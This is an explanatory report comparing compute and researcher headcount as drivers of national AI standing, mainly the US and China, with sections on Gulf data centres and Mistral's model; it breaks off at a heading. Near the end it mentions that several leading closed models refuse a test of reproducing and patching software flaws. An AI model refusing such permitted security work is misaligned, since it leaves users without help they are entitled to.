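# Computing power or researchers: which determines a country's standing in AI

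## What is meant by compute, researcher headcount and national standing

Advanced AI systems depend on computing power and on the researchers and engineers who invent the methods, write the code and decide which experiments to run. Computing power, or compute, comes from specialised chips, and developers need it both to create a model and to run it. Countries differ a good deal in how much compute and how many researchers they have. A handful of American technology companies own most of the world's AI chips, according to the research group Epoch AI. China leads in the volume of AI publications, as reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Governments can spend public money on data centres or on training and attracting scientists, so it matters to them whether a country's standing in AI depends on its chips or its researchers. The dispute is hard to settle partly because "compute",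 "researchers" and "standing" each have several meanings, and a claim can be true under one meaning but false under another.

### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one at or near the limit of what AI can do when it appears. Work on it starts with ideas, such as a change in the network's design or a cleaner mix of training text. Researchers can't tell which ideas will work without testing them, so they write code to try them and run the trials on chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, stresses that each depends on the other, since researchers can't learn which ideas were good without chips, and chips do nothing useful without researchers. Small trials use little compute but can mislead, because a trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Labs therefore need to check whether a method still works at scale, and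 Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives this as a reason why experiments take so much compute.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list what a company pays for before it releases a model. Experimental compute goes into trials at various sizes and into whole models that are never released. The company also pays for synthetic data, which is training material that other models generate. The final training run produces the released model, and it took less than half of research spending on compute at all three companies they examined.

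The final training run has two stages, which Kaplan (2026) treats separately in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a vast body of text. Reinforcement learning then rewards good attempts at tasks, which teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant. Developers measure the size of a run in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. No run uses a chip's full rated speed. Denain and Wu assume that pretraining reaches between 15% and 35% of that speed, and that reinforcement learning, during which the model has to keep generating answers, reaches less.

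After release, the chips that run a model for customers supply inference compute. Research also uses inference compute when a finished model helps with the work. Many of the chips that serve customers could run experiments instead, so a lab with a popular product has to choose between serving its users and improving its next model.

People matter most at the idea stage, though engineers also have to keep the chips in use during the final training run. Researchers' work raises algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of capability. If efficiency doubles, a lab can reach the same level with half the chips. The effects of researchers and compute are hard to separate, because good research has the same effect as more hardware and usually requires hardware to produce.

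### Chips owned, located and rented

A country's compute stock is all the AI chips it owns or can use at a given time. Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same performance. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the H100's figure (1,979 trillion) and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 chip does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

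H100-equivalents are calculated from chips' specifications, which overstates what some chips can do in practice. The H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to fit American export rules, counts the same as an H100 because it has the same peak speed. Denain and Wu point out that it moves data more slowly, and they assume that developers get less out of it. Sales totals also overstate the computing power in use, because chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's cumulative sales at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

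Assigning chips to a country is harder, because a company from one country can own a chip that is located in a second and used by a company from a third. In its ownership figures, Epoch AI assigns each chip to its owner's country. It counts as Chinese the chips it infers were sold to firms based in China, and excludes smuggled chips and those that Chinese firms rent from foreign cloud companies.

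A country's compute can be counted by location or by ownership, and the results differ. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, which the study uses as a proxy for computing capacity. The estimate is rough because the data end in 2024, coverage of China is thin, and projects worth 36% of the total had no identifiable operator. Still, it shows that a government that counts every data centre on its soil as national compute may be including a good deal that foreign companies run and that foreign governments could reach through those companies. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that "sovereign" capability in European debates can mean either capability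 located in a country or capability that is also owned there.

Rented compute adds to what a country's labs can use for as long as the lease lasts. Chinese firms that could not buy the best American chips could rent time on them in other countries until the US Commerce Department announced a rule against the practice on 16 November 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad*, 2026). The countries most affected include Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026). Chinese labs could train models on this rented capacity, but neither a count by owner nor a count by location would have credited it to China.

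Among leading developers, the gap between compute owned and compute used is widest at OpenAI and Anthropic, which own almost none of the hardware they work with. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, so ranking developers by ownership would make both look minor. Ownership would overstate the compute available to Google's AI lab, Google DeepMind. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but it rents much of this out and uses some of the rest for advertising and search, so Google DeepMind probably had less than half of Google's total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much compute five leading American developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025.

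| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent's |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly its parent's |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its parent's |

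Some of these figures are more reliable than others. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the group estimated the number of chips from this power draw, using the mix of models that Nvidia was selling and the wattage of each. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives a similar estimate of 1.64 million. The Anthropic figure relies on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. The memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was only 42% of OpenAI's. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the main unknown is how the parent company divides its chips.

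The snapshot is also a year old. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and says OpenAI's is growing more slowly, at about threefold a year.

The American labs' renting of compute makes little difference to a national comparison, because they rent it from American companies. Renting would matter a great deal for a country whose best lab got all its compute from foreign providers.

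### Counting researchers

Researcher headcount is the number of people doing AI research. No country keeps a register of them, so analysts use proxies, usually the staff of AI companies or people with papers at NeurIPS, one of the field's most selective conferences. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* uses NeurIPS authors to represent roughly the top fifth of researchers and tracks them from where they studied to where they work. *The Economist*'s count, reproduced in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), includes only each paper's first author, classified by place of work. Stanford HAI counts anyone with visible output, such as papers, datasets or models, and finds 220,520 "AI authors and inventors" in the United States. Its source does not cover China, so the count cannot be used to compare the two countries.

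All of these counts treat one researcher as equal to another. If a few hundred people produce most of the important ideas, a country can lead the count and still be short of talent. Author lists also don't show what people work on, so a specialist in medical imaging counts the same as a specialist in pretraining, though only the second is likely to work on a frontier model. Affiliations are a poor guide to employers, too. AI World's analysis of NeurIPS 2025 found that many leading authors hold a university post and a company post at once, and its tally can include both. Researchers whose employers keep their methods secret may publish little, so conference counts probably understate the number of researchers at frontier labs.

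National standing also depends on which country gets the credit. A researcher who grew up and studied in Beijing and now works in California is Chinese talent by one rule and American by another. Someone at Google DeepMind in London works in Britain for an American owner. Stanford HAI assigns a model to every country where at least one of its authors has an institution, so the same model can count twice, but its ranking of organisations lists DeepMind's work under Google. Each rule is defensible, but place of work is probably the most useful for explaining what makes a country's models good. The owner's nationality still matters because the results may belong to a company from another country.

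Researcher headcount now leaves out some research labour, because AI systems do part of the work using inference compute. In *Anthropic's Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company proposes to publish how much of its AI research AI does. An automated researcher, in the full sense, would be an AI system that can do the work of a human AI researcher.

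### National standing

National standing here means how capable a country's best models are and how far they lag behind the world's best. Measuring capability requires a common scale, because developers test their models on different benchmarks and old benchmarks become too easy. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes one such scale. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method that places test difficulty and model ability on the same scale, so a model can receive a score without taking every test.

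The lag between two countries is the time between the dates when their best models first reach the same score. If an American model first reaches a given score in January and the best Chinese model reaches it in August, China is seven months behind. A lag in months is easy to understand, but the same lag represents a larger difference in ability when progress is faster. A lag can also be short partly because followers learn from the leader. They read the leader's papers and hear the rumours, and some practise distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Part of a follower's standing may therefore depend on compute and researchers in another country.

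How widely a country uses AI is a separate measure from its standing. A country whose offices and hospitals all use foreign models has low standing in the sense used here, even though it may gain more from AI than a country with an excellent lab and few customers. The number of notable models a country releases is also a separate measure, because a model can count as notable for its citations or historical importance without being near the frontier.

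### Three readings of "which matters more"

Someone who says that compute matters more than talent may mean that chips account for the difference between two countries' records so far. They may instead mean that adding more chips now would do more than adding more researchers, or that compute is a binding constraint, so scarce that more researchers would add nothing until the shortage ends. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

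An invented example shows how they come apart. Country A has 1,000 researchers and a million chips for research; country B has 1,500 researchers and 100,000 chips. Tadepalli uses a simple formula, which comes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for the pace at which AI methods improve:

pace ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

On these numbers, A advances about 2.3 times as fast as B. A's tenfold advantage in chips alone would make it 2.8 times as fast, but B's larger staff reduces that lead by a factor of 1.25. The difference in compute therefore more than explains the gap. But 10% more researchers would raise B's pace by 5.4%, compared with 4.4% for 10% more chips, so at the margin researchers add slightly more. Per dollar, the order could reverse, depending on what 150 researchers and 10,000 chips cost. Neither input is a binding constraint, because under this formula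 more of either always helps.

Suppose instead that every researcher needs exactly 100 chips, can't work with fewer and gains nothing from more. A's 1,000 researchers use 100,000 chips, and the other 900,000 sit idle. B has enough chips for only 1,000 of its 1,500 researchers. The two countries advance at the same pace, but A is limited by its number of researchers and B by its number of chips. If B hired another 150 researchers, they would have no chips to use, like the 500 already waiting.

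The two cases differ in their elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily one input replaces another as their relative prices change. In Greenblatt's formula σ is 1, and where the proportions are fixed it is 0. Economists call inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

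## American and Chinese chips, researchers and models

The United States and China are far ahead of every other country in AI, so arguments about compute and talent usually start by comparing them. The United States has several times as much compute, China educates more of the researchers, and the best Chinese models are released some months after American models of similar ability. Estimates of these gaps depend a lot on the method used, most of all for compute.

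### China's share of the world's compute

Published estimates of China's share run from about 5% to about 15%, mostly because they count different things.

The lowest estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which put the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold up to the end of 2025. Epoch AI drew on chipmakers' accounts, analysts' estimates and figures for capital spending. By this count, Chinese companies together owned less than any one of the top American cloud companies, and their share had been falling. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71%.

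That figure left out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used two methods. The first added up the chips that indictments and press investigations reported as diverted from legitimate supply chains, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled up the total on the assumption that about a quarter of such trade comes to light. This gave a median of about 530,000. The second multiplied the likely number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each handled, which gave a median of about 700,000. The rough agreement is reassuring, but the detection rate is close to a guess. Epoch AI allows anything from 10% to 80%, which could change the first estimate several-fold. Adding the 660,000 raises China's stock from a little over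 1 million H100-equivalents to somewhat under 2 million, or roughly 9% of the world's total.

*Geopolitics of AI*, from Epoch AI, uses trade and production data to reach a similar estimate. It estimates that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. This method tracks where chips go, regardless of who owns them. It may also count some smuggled chips, because China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The 9% and 10% figures therefore probably describe much the same stock of chips.

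The 11% figure is close to these only by coincidence. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* derives it from the same ownership data that gave 5%, but measures the chips by the electricity they draw instead of the calculations they can do. Chinese chips need more power for the same work, so China's share roughly doubles. Measuring in gigawatts therefore overstates how much Chinese labs can compute, though the forecast uses the unit partly because it is useful for planning an electricity grid.

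The highest figure, which is also the oldest, comes from a chart that MUFG published in early 2026. It gave the United States 75% and China 15%, and credited Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. The underlying data are a list of known computing clusters. The Federal Reserve (2026), whose own chart of the list runs to July 2025, warns that the Chinese entries include only verified systems and should be read as lower bounds. Epoch AI estimates that its cluster data cover just 10–20% of the world's capacity, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI*. The MUFG figure deserves less weight than the others because a share calculated from such an incomplete list depends on whose data centres are easier to find.

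None of these counts includes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to include them and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 460,000 of these are foreign chips that China bought legally, 452,000 are smuggled, 904,000 are Chinese-made and just over 1 million are rented. The total is about 14% of the 20 million that Epoch AI counts worldwide. A colleague who separately estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models reached nearly the same number.

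The estimate for rented chips is the weakest. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the total between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, and cloud companies don't publish the real figure. ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese labs can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That objection looks weak for a large foreign data centre, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another rather than with engineers in Beijing. It is stronger for capacity scattered over many small sites.

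| Chinese share | Source | What it measures | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 5% | Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Performance of chips owned | Smuggled and rented chips |
| About 10% | Epoch AI, October 2026 | Performance of chips by destination, since 2022 | Chips rented abroad |
| About 11% | Europe 2031, 2026 | Electric power of chips owned | Differences in efficiency |
| About 14% | ChinaTalk, undated | Performance of chips owned, smuggled or rented | None by design, but rentals are very uncertain |
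| About 15% | MUFG, early 2026 | Known computing clusters | Most of the world's clusters |

A range of 9% to 14% seems the most reasonable for comparing what labs can use. On that range, the United States has five to eight times China's compute.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, runs a data-centre campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia that illustrates the shortage. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's capacity from satellite images in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They counted the cooling units on and around each building, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to infer how much power the servers could draw. They could tell that some cooling fans were turning, and so that the buildings were in use, from coloured smears in the images. They then inferred which chips were probably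 inside from Huawei's sales figures, allowing four months for installation.

Cottier and Bye estimated that Horinger has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C is about three-quarters as fast as an H100, so the site holds around 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000). The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power, or over 1 million H100-equivalents. All Chinese companies together owned about that much at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Horinger may not be China's largest site, but Cottier and Bye thought only two others were likely to match it, and those would exceed it slightly at most.

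Horinger also illustrates the gap between 5% and 11%. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the power of its computing equipment at 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 came to about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

China is short of chips rather than electricity. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a layer-by-layer study by the research firm Rhodium Group, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rate China ahead in energy but the "G7+" countries dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. Huawei can't make enough chips, and Epoch AI expects its 2026 output to provide less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's.

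### Researchers by origin and by workplace

By contrast, more AI researchers come from China than from the United States. *The Economist* studied a sample of the researchers at NeurIPS 2025 and found that 51% had started out in China, up from 29% in 2019. No other country can have come close in 2025. These figures count researchers by origin, and some may now work elsewhere.

Measured by where researchers work, China has been catching up from far behind. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that 59% of a sample of NeurIPS 2019 authors worked at American institutions and 11% at Chinese ones. By 2022 the shares were 42% and 28%. The American lead had shrunk from 48 percentage points to 14 in three years, and at that rate it would have disappeared in early 2024. China is therefore probably ahead by workplace as well, though by a smaller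 margin than the 51% suggests.

The American total depends heavily on people from China. Of the 2019 researchers at American institutions, 31% had taken their first degree in the United States and 27% in China. The original sample of 675 authors included 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions. To find out whether political tension had since driven such researchers back to China, Sheehan and Zhuang, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, looked up where each of the 100 worked in 2025. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Among those who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

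This is good evidence that established researchers stayed through years of visa trouble, pandemic travel bans and prosecutions of Chinese scientists. It doesn't show what younger people are doing, because everyone in the group had reached an American institution by 2019. The later conference data suggest that more Chinese students now stay in China from the start. If so, the American share of researchers could fall even if almost everyone already in the United States stays.

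A count of ten departures in a hundred also doesn't measure how much talent left. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, returned to China and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, now China's best with downloadable weights. Two of the other returnees took leading roles at large technology companies, and five became professors at top universities.

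### How many months Chinese models are behind

Most estimates of China's lag compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the open-weight lag is a rough proxy for China's. If a Chinese company has a better model that it keeps closed, the true national lag is shorter.

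The most recent estimate of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones is also one of the shortest. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a scale on which the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on 3 December 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so the American lead doesn't automatically extend to American labs that publish their weights.

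Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its capabilities index between January and May 2026, about as large as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

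The choice of tests explains much of the spread. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 benchmarks, a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers can train for public benchmarks, deliberately or not. According to 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models mid 2026*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks open-model labs are very good at keeping pace on established benchmarks, but closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores. If he is right, the gap a user would notice is closer to half a year or more than to three or four months.

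The measured lag also depends on the date. When Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, Raschka's measure of the lag was 64 days. It grew to 93 by 3 December only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Any such measure falls at each release and then grows daily, so an estimate made just after a strong Chinese release will understate China's usual lag.

Scores can change even faster. In October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Kimi had scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. By early December, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the same index. New American models account for some of the change, but the index's tests also change between versions, which is why Raschka used a different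 scale.

All these figures compare publicly available models. Labs in either country may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Goujon and colleagues rate AI models as "at parity" between China and the G7+ countries. That is defensible as a broad grade, but it hides a lag that appears in every dated estimate.

### Why the lag is shorter than the compute gap implies

China has at least as many researchers as the United States by the available counts, but it has far less compute and somewhat worse models. Taken alone, this comparison suggests that compute matters more, because China should be level or ahead if the number of researchers determined a country's standing.

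Conference counts are a poor guide to who builds frontier models, which weakens the inference. A few thousand people at American labs, some of them educated in China, could contribute more to these models than a much larger number elsewhere. China's rise in the counts is also recent, and students who published their first paper in 2025 will have had little effect on the models of 2026.

The size of the lag is harder to square with the view that compute decides. Suppose that a country's best model depended only on its compute stock. China would then be where the United States was when it had as much compute as China has now, and the lag would be

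lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth in compute).

The world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Tech Jack Solutions, which cites Epoch AI's data. If American compute grew at that rate, a fivefold gap would mean a lag of about 16 months. A fourteenfold gap, the figure from the ownership data excluding smuggled chips, would mean about 27 months. Both are longer than the highest estimate of the actual lag, which is ten months.

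Diminishing returns are a common explanation for the difference. They explain why the scores are close, since the last million chips add little, but they can't by themselves explain why the lag is short. The leader faced the same diminishing returns as it advanced from China's present level to its own, and the lag is the time that took.

The lag shortens when something improves models in both countries at once, especially better methods that spread quickly. If shared methods tripled algorithmic efficiency every year, for example, a lab's effective computing power would grow about tenfold a year (3.3 from more hardware multiplied by 3 from better methods), and the predicted lag would fall to between 8 and 14 months. That range overlaps with the estimates from private benchmarks but is still above those from public ones.

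National totals also exaggerate the difference in compute between leading American and Chinese labs. Much of the American stock serves advertising, search and cloud customers, and the part used for frontier AI is split among several companies that duplicate much of each other's work. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, close to China's entire stock, including smuggled chips. Even if six leading Chinese companies had shared China's stock equally and used all of it for frontier AI, each would have had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a little under a fifth of OpenAI's compute. That is still a large amount, and a final training run needs only part of it.

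Talent could account for the rest. A skilled team with few chips has reason to get more out of each one, as the Chinese lab DeepSeek is often said to have done. Copying from published papers or through distillation could also account for it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says China's companies have stayed close because of smuggled chips, chips rented just outside China and the outputs of American models.

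Changes in the lag over time hint at which matters more. Under Greenblatt's formula, a country with a seventh of the American compute and 20% more researchers would improve its methods a little under half as fast as the US. If neither country benefited from the other's work, China's methods would therefore fall about six months further behind every year. Epoch AI's average estimate of the lag was around three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and Raschka's figure for December is three. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek's R1 model, so it may have widened since, but the general estimates show it growing by far less than six months a year. Either the formula gives compute too much weight, or China is benefiting a good deal from American work.

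Lambert, too, was surprised that the top closed models hadn't pulled further ahead in late 2025 and early 2026, given the difference in compute. Copying explains a lag that stays short but doesn't close slightly better than superior talent does, since a follower can only copy what already exists. This is weak evidence, though, because a very good team that is short of chips could lag in much the same way.

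### What two countries can prove

China's position contradicts the claim that the number of researchers alone determines a country's standing in AI, at least if conference counts are a reliable guide. The short lag of Chinese models behind American ones also shows that standing doesn't depend only on a country's stock of computing power.

Comparisons of the United States and China can't show how much chips and researchers each contribute, because the countries differ in many other ways that could explain the same pattern. For example, American labs have far more revenue. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Revenue pays for both chips and the most sought-after researchers, so compute and talent may both be proxies for wealth.

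A country's standing in AI can also affect how much computing power it has. A lab with the best model attracts customers and investors and can then pay for more compute, so chips and standing would be strongly correlated even if good researchers had produced the first success. Following one country over time helps only a little, because chips, staff and methods have all grown together. Better evidence would come from cases in which one input changed and the others did not, or at least from a larger set of countries and labs.

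### Heim's argument for total compute

In a RAND commentary of May 2025, Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute policy, argued that the main American advantage is in total compute and that comparing the best models misses it. He accepted that Chinese models were closing the gap. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) quotes his conclusion that "compute advantage compounds into a broader economic advantage over time."

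The reasoning starts from the difference between training a model and using it. A developer does the final training run once, and a country with far fewer chips than the leader can still train a good model. The computing power needed to use the model grows with every user and every task. If the United States and China had identical models, their benchmark scores would be equal, but with seven times the chips the United States could run about seven times as many copies to write software, serve customers or do experiments. The income from that work could pay for more chips, and the experiments could improve the next model.

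The revenue gap between the American and Chinese labs fits this argument, though prices and access to foreign markets also affect revenue. There are also reasons to discount the sevenfold advantage. Many American chips are used for work unrelated to frontier AI. And because the Kimi models are open-weight, they can spread without Chinese chips. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many American startups now build on Chinese open models. Those startups can run them on American hardware, which gives Moonshot influence without using its own compute, but most of the income from running the models goes to the chips' owners.

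Heim's claim concerns economic advantage, so it could be true even if the lag between the best models stays at a few months. It matters to national standing only if the extra compute produces better models, which should widen the American lead. Nineteen months after he wrote, the general estimates show no clear widening. On Raschka's scale, the major Chinese releases have moved closer to the leader, from 130 days behind for DeepSeek-R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

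## Countries with many researchers or many chips, but not both

The United States and China each have a lot of both compute and research talent, so countries with plenty of one and little of the other would be a better test of which matters more. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have small research communities and are spending heavily on chips. Britain, Canada and France have long traditions of AI research but little compute of their own. These five countries offer a rough comparison at best, because OpenAI will use many of the Gulf's new chips and Google owns Britain's most important lab.

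Compute is scarce outside the two leading countries. Epoch AI's customs data show that all other countries combined received about 18% of the AI compute supplied since 2022, and the older cluster data in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put their share at about 10%. Europe 2031 puts Europe's share of the world's AI compute at roughly 5%. If the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, Europe has about 1 million, which is less than OpenAI alone used at the end of 2025.

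Some rankings give very different results because they count data centres that don't exist yet. In TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, the UAE comes second in the world with 23.1 million H100-equivalents, followed by Saudi Arabia with 7.2 million and South Korea with 5.1 million. The whole world had just over 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), so most of the Emirati total must be planned sites. The same ranking puts "AI-related engagement" at 50% of employment in South Korea, which is hard to believe.

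### Data centres in the Gulf

The UAE's main project is a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced that G42, an Emirati AI company, would build it with American partners. The first part of the campus, Stargate UAE, should eventually draw 1 gigawatt. On 18 November 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still listed no working chips there. In December, Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reported that the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts of capacity, were complete. Epoch AI expects them to hold about 253,000 H100-equivalents. That would be a large site anywhere outside the United States, but its power capacity is only 4% of what is planned for the campus. Other Emirati data centres already run AI chips, though there is no reliable national total.

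Saudi Arabia is at an earlier stage. Humain, an AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, plans more than 6 gigawatts of data center capacity and wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion, the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية reports in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that 1 gigawatt at Stargate UAE will cost about $38 billion. At that price, $2.5 billion would pay for about 1% of Humain's plan, although developers usually borrow much of the cost.

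The chips at Stargate UAE will probably belong to G42, but Epoch AI lists OpenAI as their user. Counting compute by location or owner would therefore credit the UAE with chips that serve an American lab. The country may still gain a great deal from the site. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) quotes the chairman of Oracle, one of the partners, as expecting it to connect every Emirati agency and business to the most advanced models. More than 80% of employees in the UAE already use AI at work at least semi-regularly, against 58% worldwide, according to The National's *UAE among top nations in AI adoption and talent retention* (2026). But most of the models would be foreign, so this use adds nothing to the UAE's standing in AI.

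The UAE does make its own models. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B in 2023, then one of the largest open-weight models. The institute trained it on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon, so a government with money and a capable team didn't need a large data centre at home. Emirati models have not reached the frontier since. In October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis rated a French model the best from outside the United States and China (Downing, 2026, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). By that ranking, no Emirati or Saudi model rated higher than the French one, though comparable scores for them are hard to find.

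Figures for researchers are worse than those for chips. The National reports that the UAE ranks high for keeping its AI talent, but a small country can keep nearly all its researchers and still have few.

### Mistral's 3,800 chips

The French model, Mistral Large 4, is the cleanest comparison because a French company built it with its own staff and hardware. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its European data centres. Each chip does about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so the cluster equals about 9,500 H100s. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 180 times as much computing power, though across all its work rather than for one model.

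Training took about two months, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026). If the chips ran at 15% to 35% of their rated speed, the range that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining, the total was

3,800 chips × 5 × 10^15 operations per second × 5.2 million seconds × 0.15 to 0.35 ≈ 1.5 to 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

With that, Mistral produced a respectable model, though some way behind the best. The preview version scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind open models from four Chinese companies and level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 that month, possibly on a slightly different version of the index. Mistral then spent three more weeks on reinforcement learning before releasing the weights. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, reports that the released model scored 26 and came tenth of 23 models,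 but on a newer and harder version of the index.

Results on individual tests vary more. On FrontierCode 2.0, which grades whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's code, Mistral reports 19.7% for Large 4, slightly better than the Chinese open models it chose for comparison. Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Large 4 looks strongest in cybersecurity, where it has the highest score of any model on a test of reproducing and patching real software flaws. Maier points out that several leading closed models score near zero on that test because they refuse the task, so the scores partly reflect how cautious a model is.

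Raschka gives no lag for Large 4, but the figures for Moonshot's models allow a rough minimum estimate. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind closed models at its release and was out by the time Large 4 appeared on 6 October, so closed models must have reached K3's level by early July. If K3 was the Moonshot model that outscored Large 4, closed models had also passed Large 4's level by then, and France was at least five months behind in early December. This estimate mixes two indexes and ignores the later training, and the true lag could be considerably longer.

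Mistral's three founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, where they had worked with far more compute than a French start-up could buy. Some of what looks like French talent making up for scarce hardware may be experience gained on American hardware.

### Google DeepMind in London

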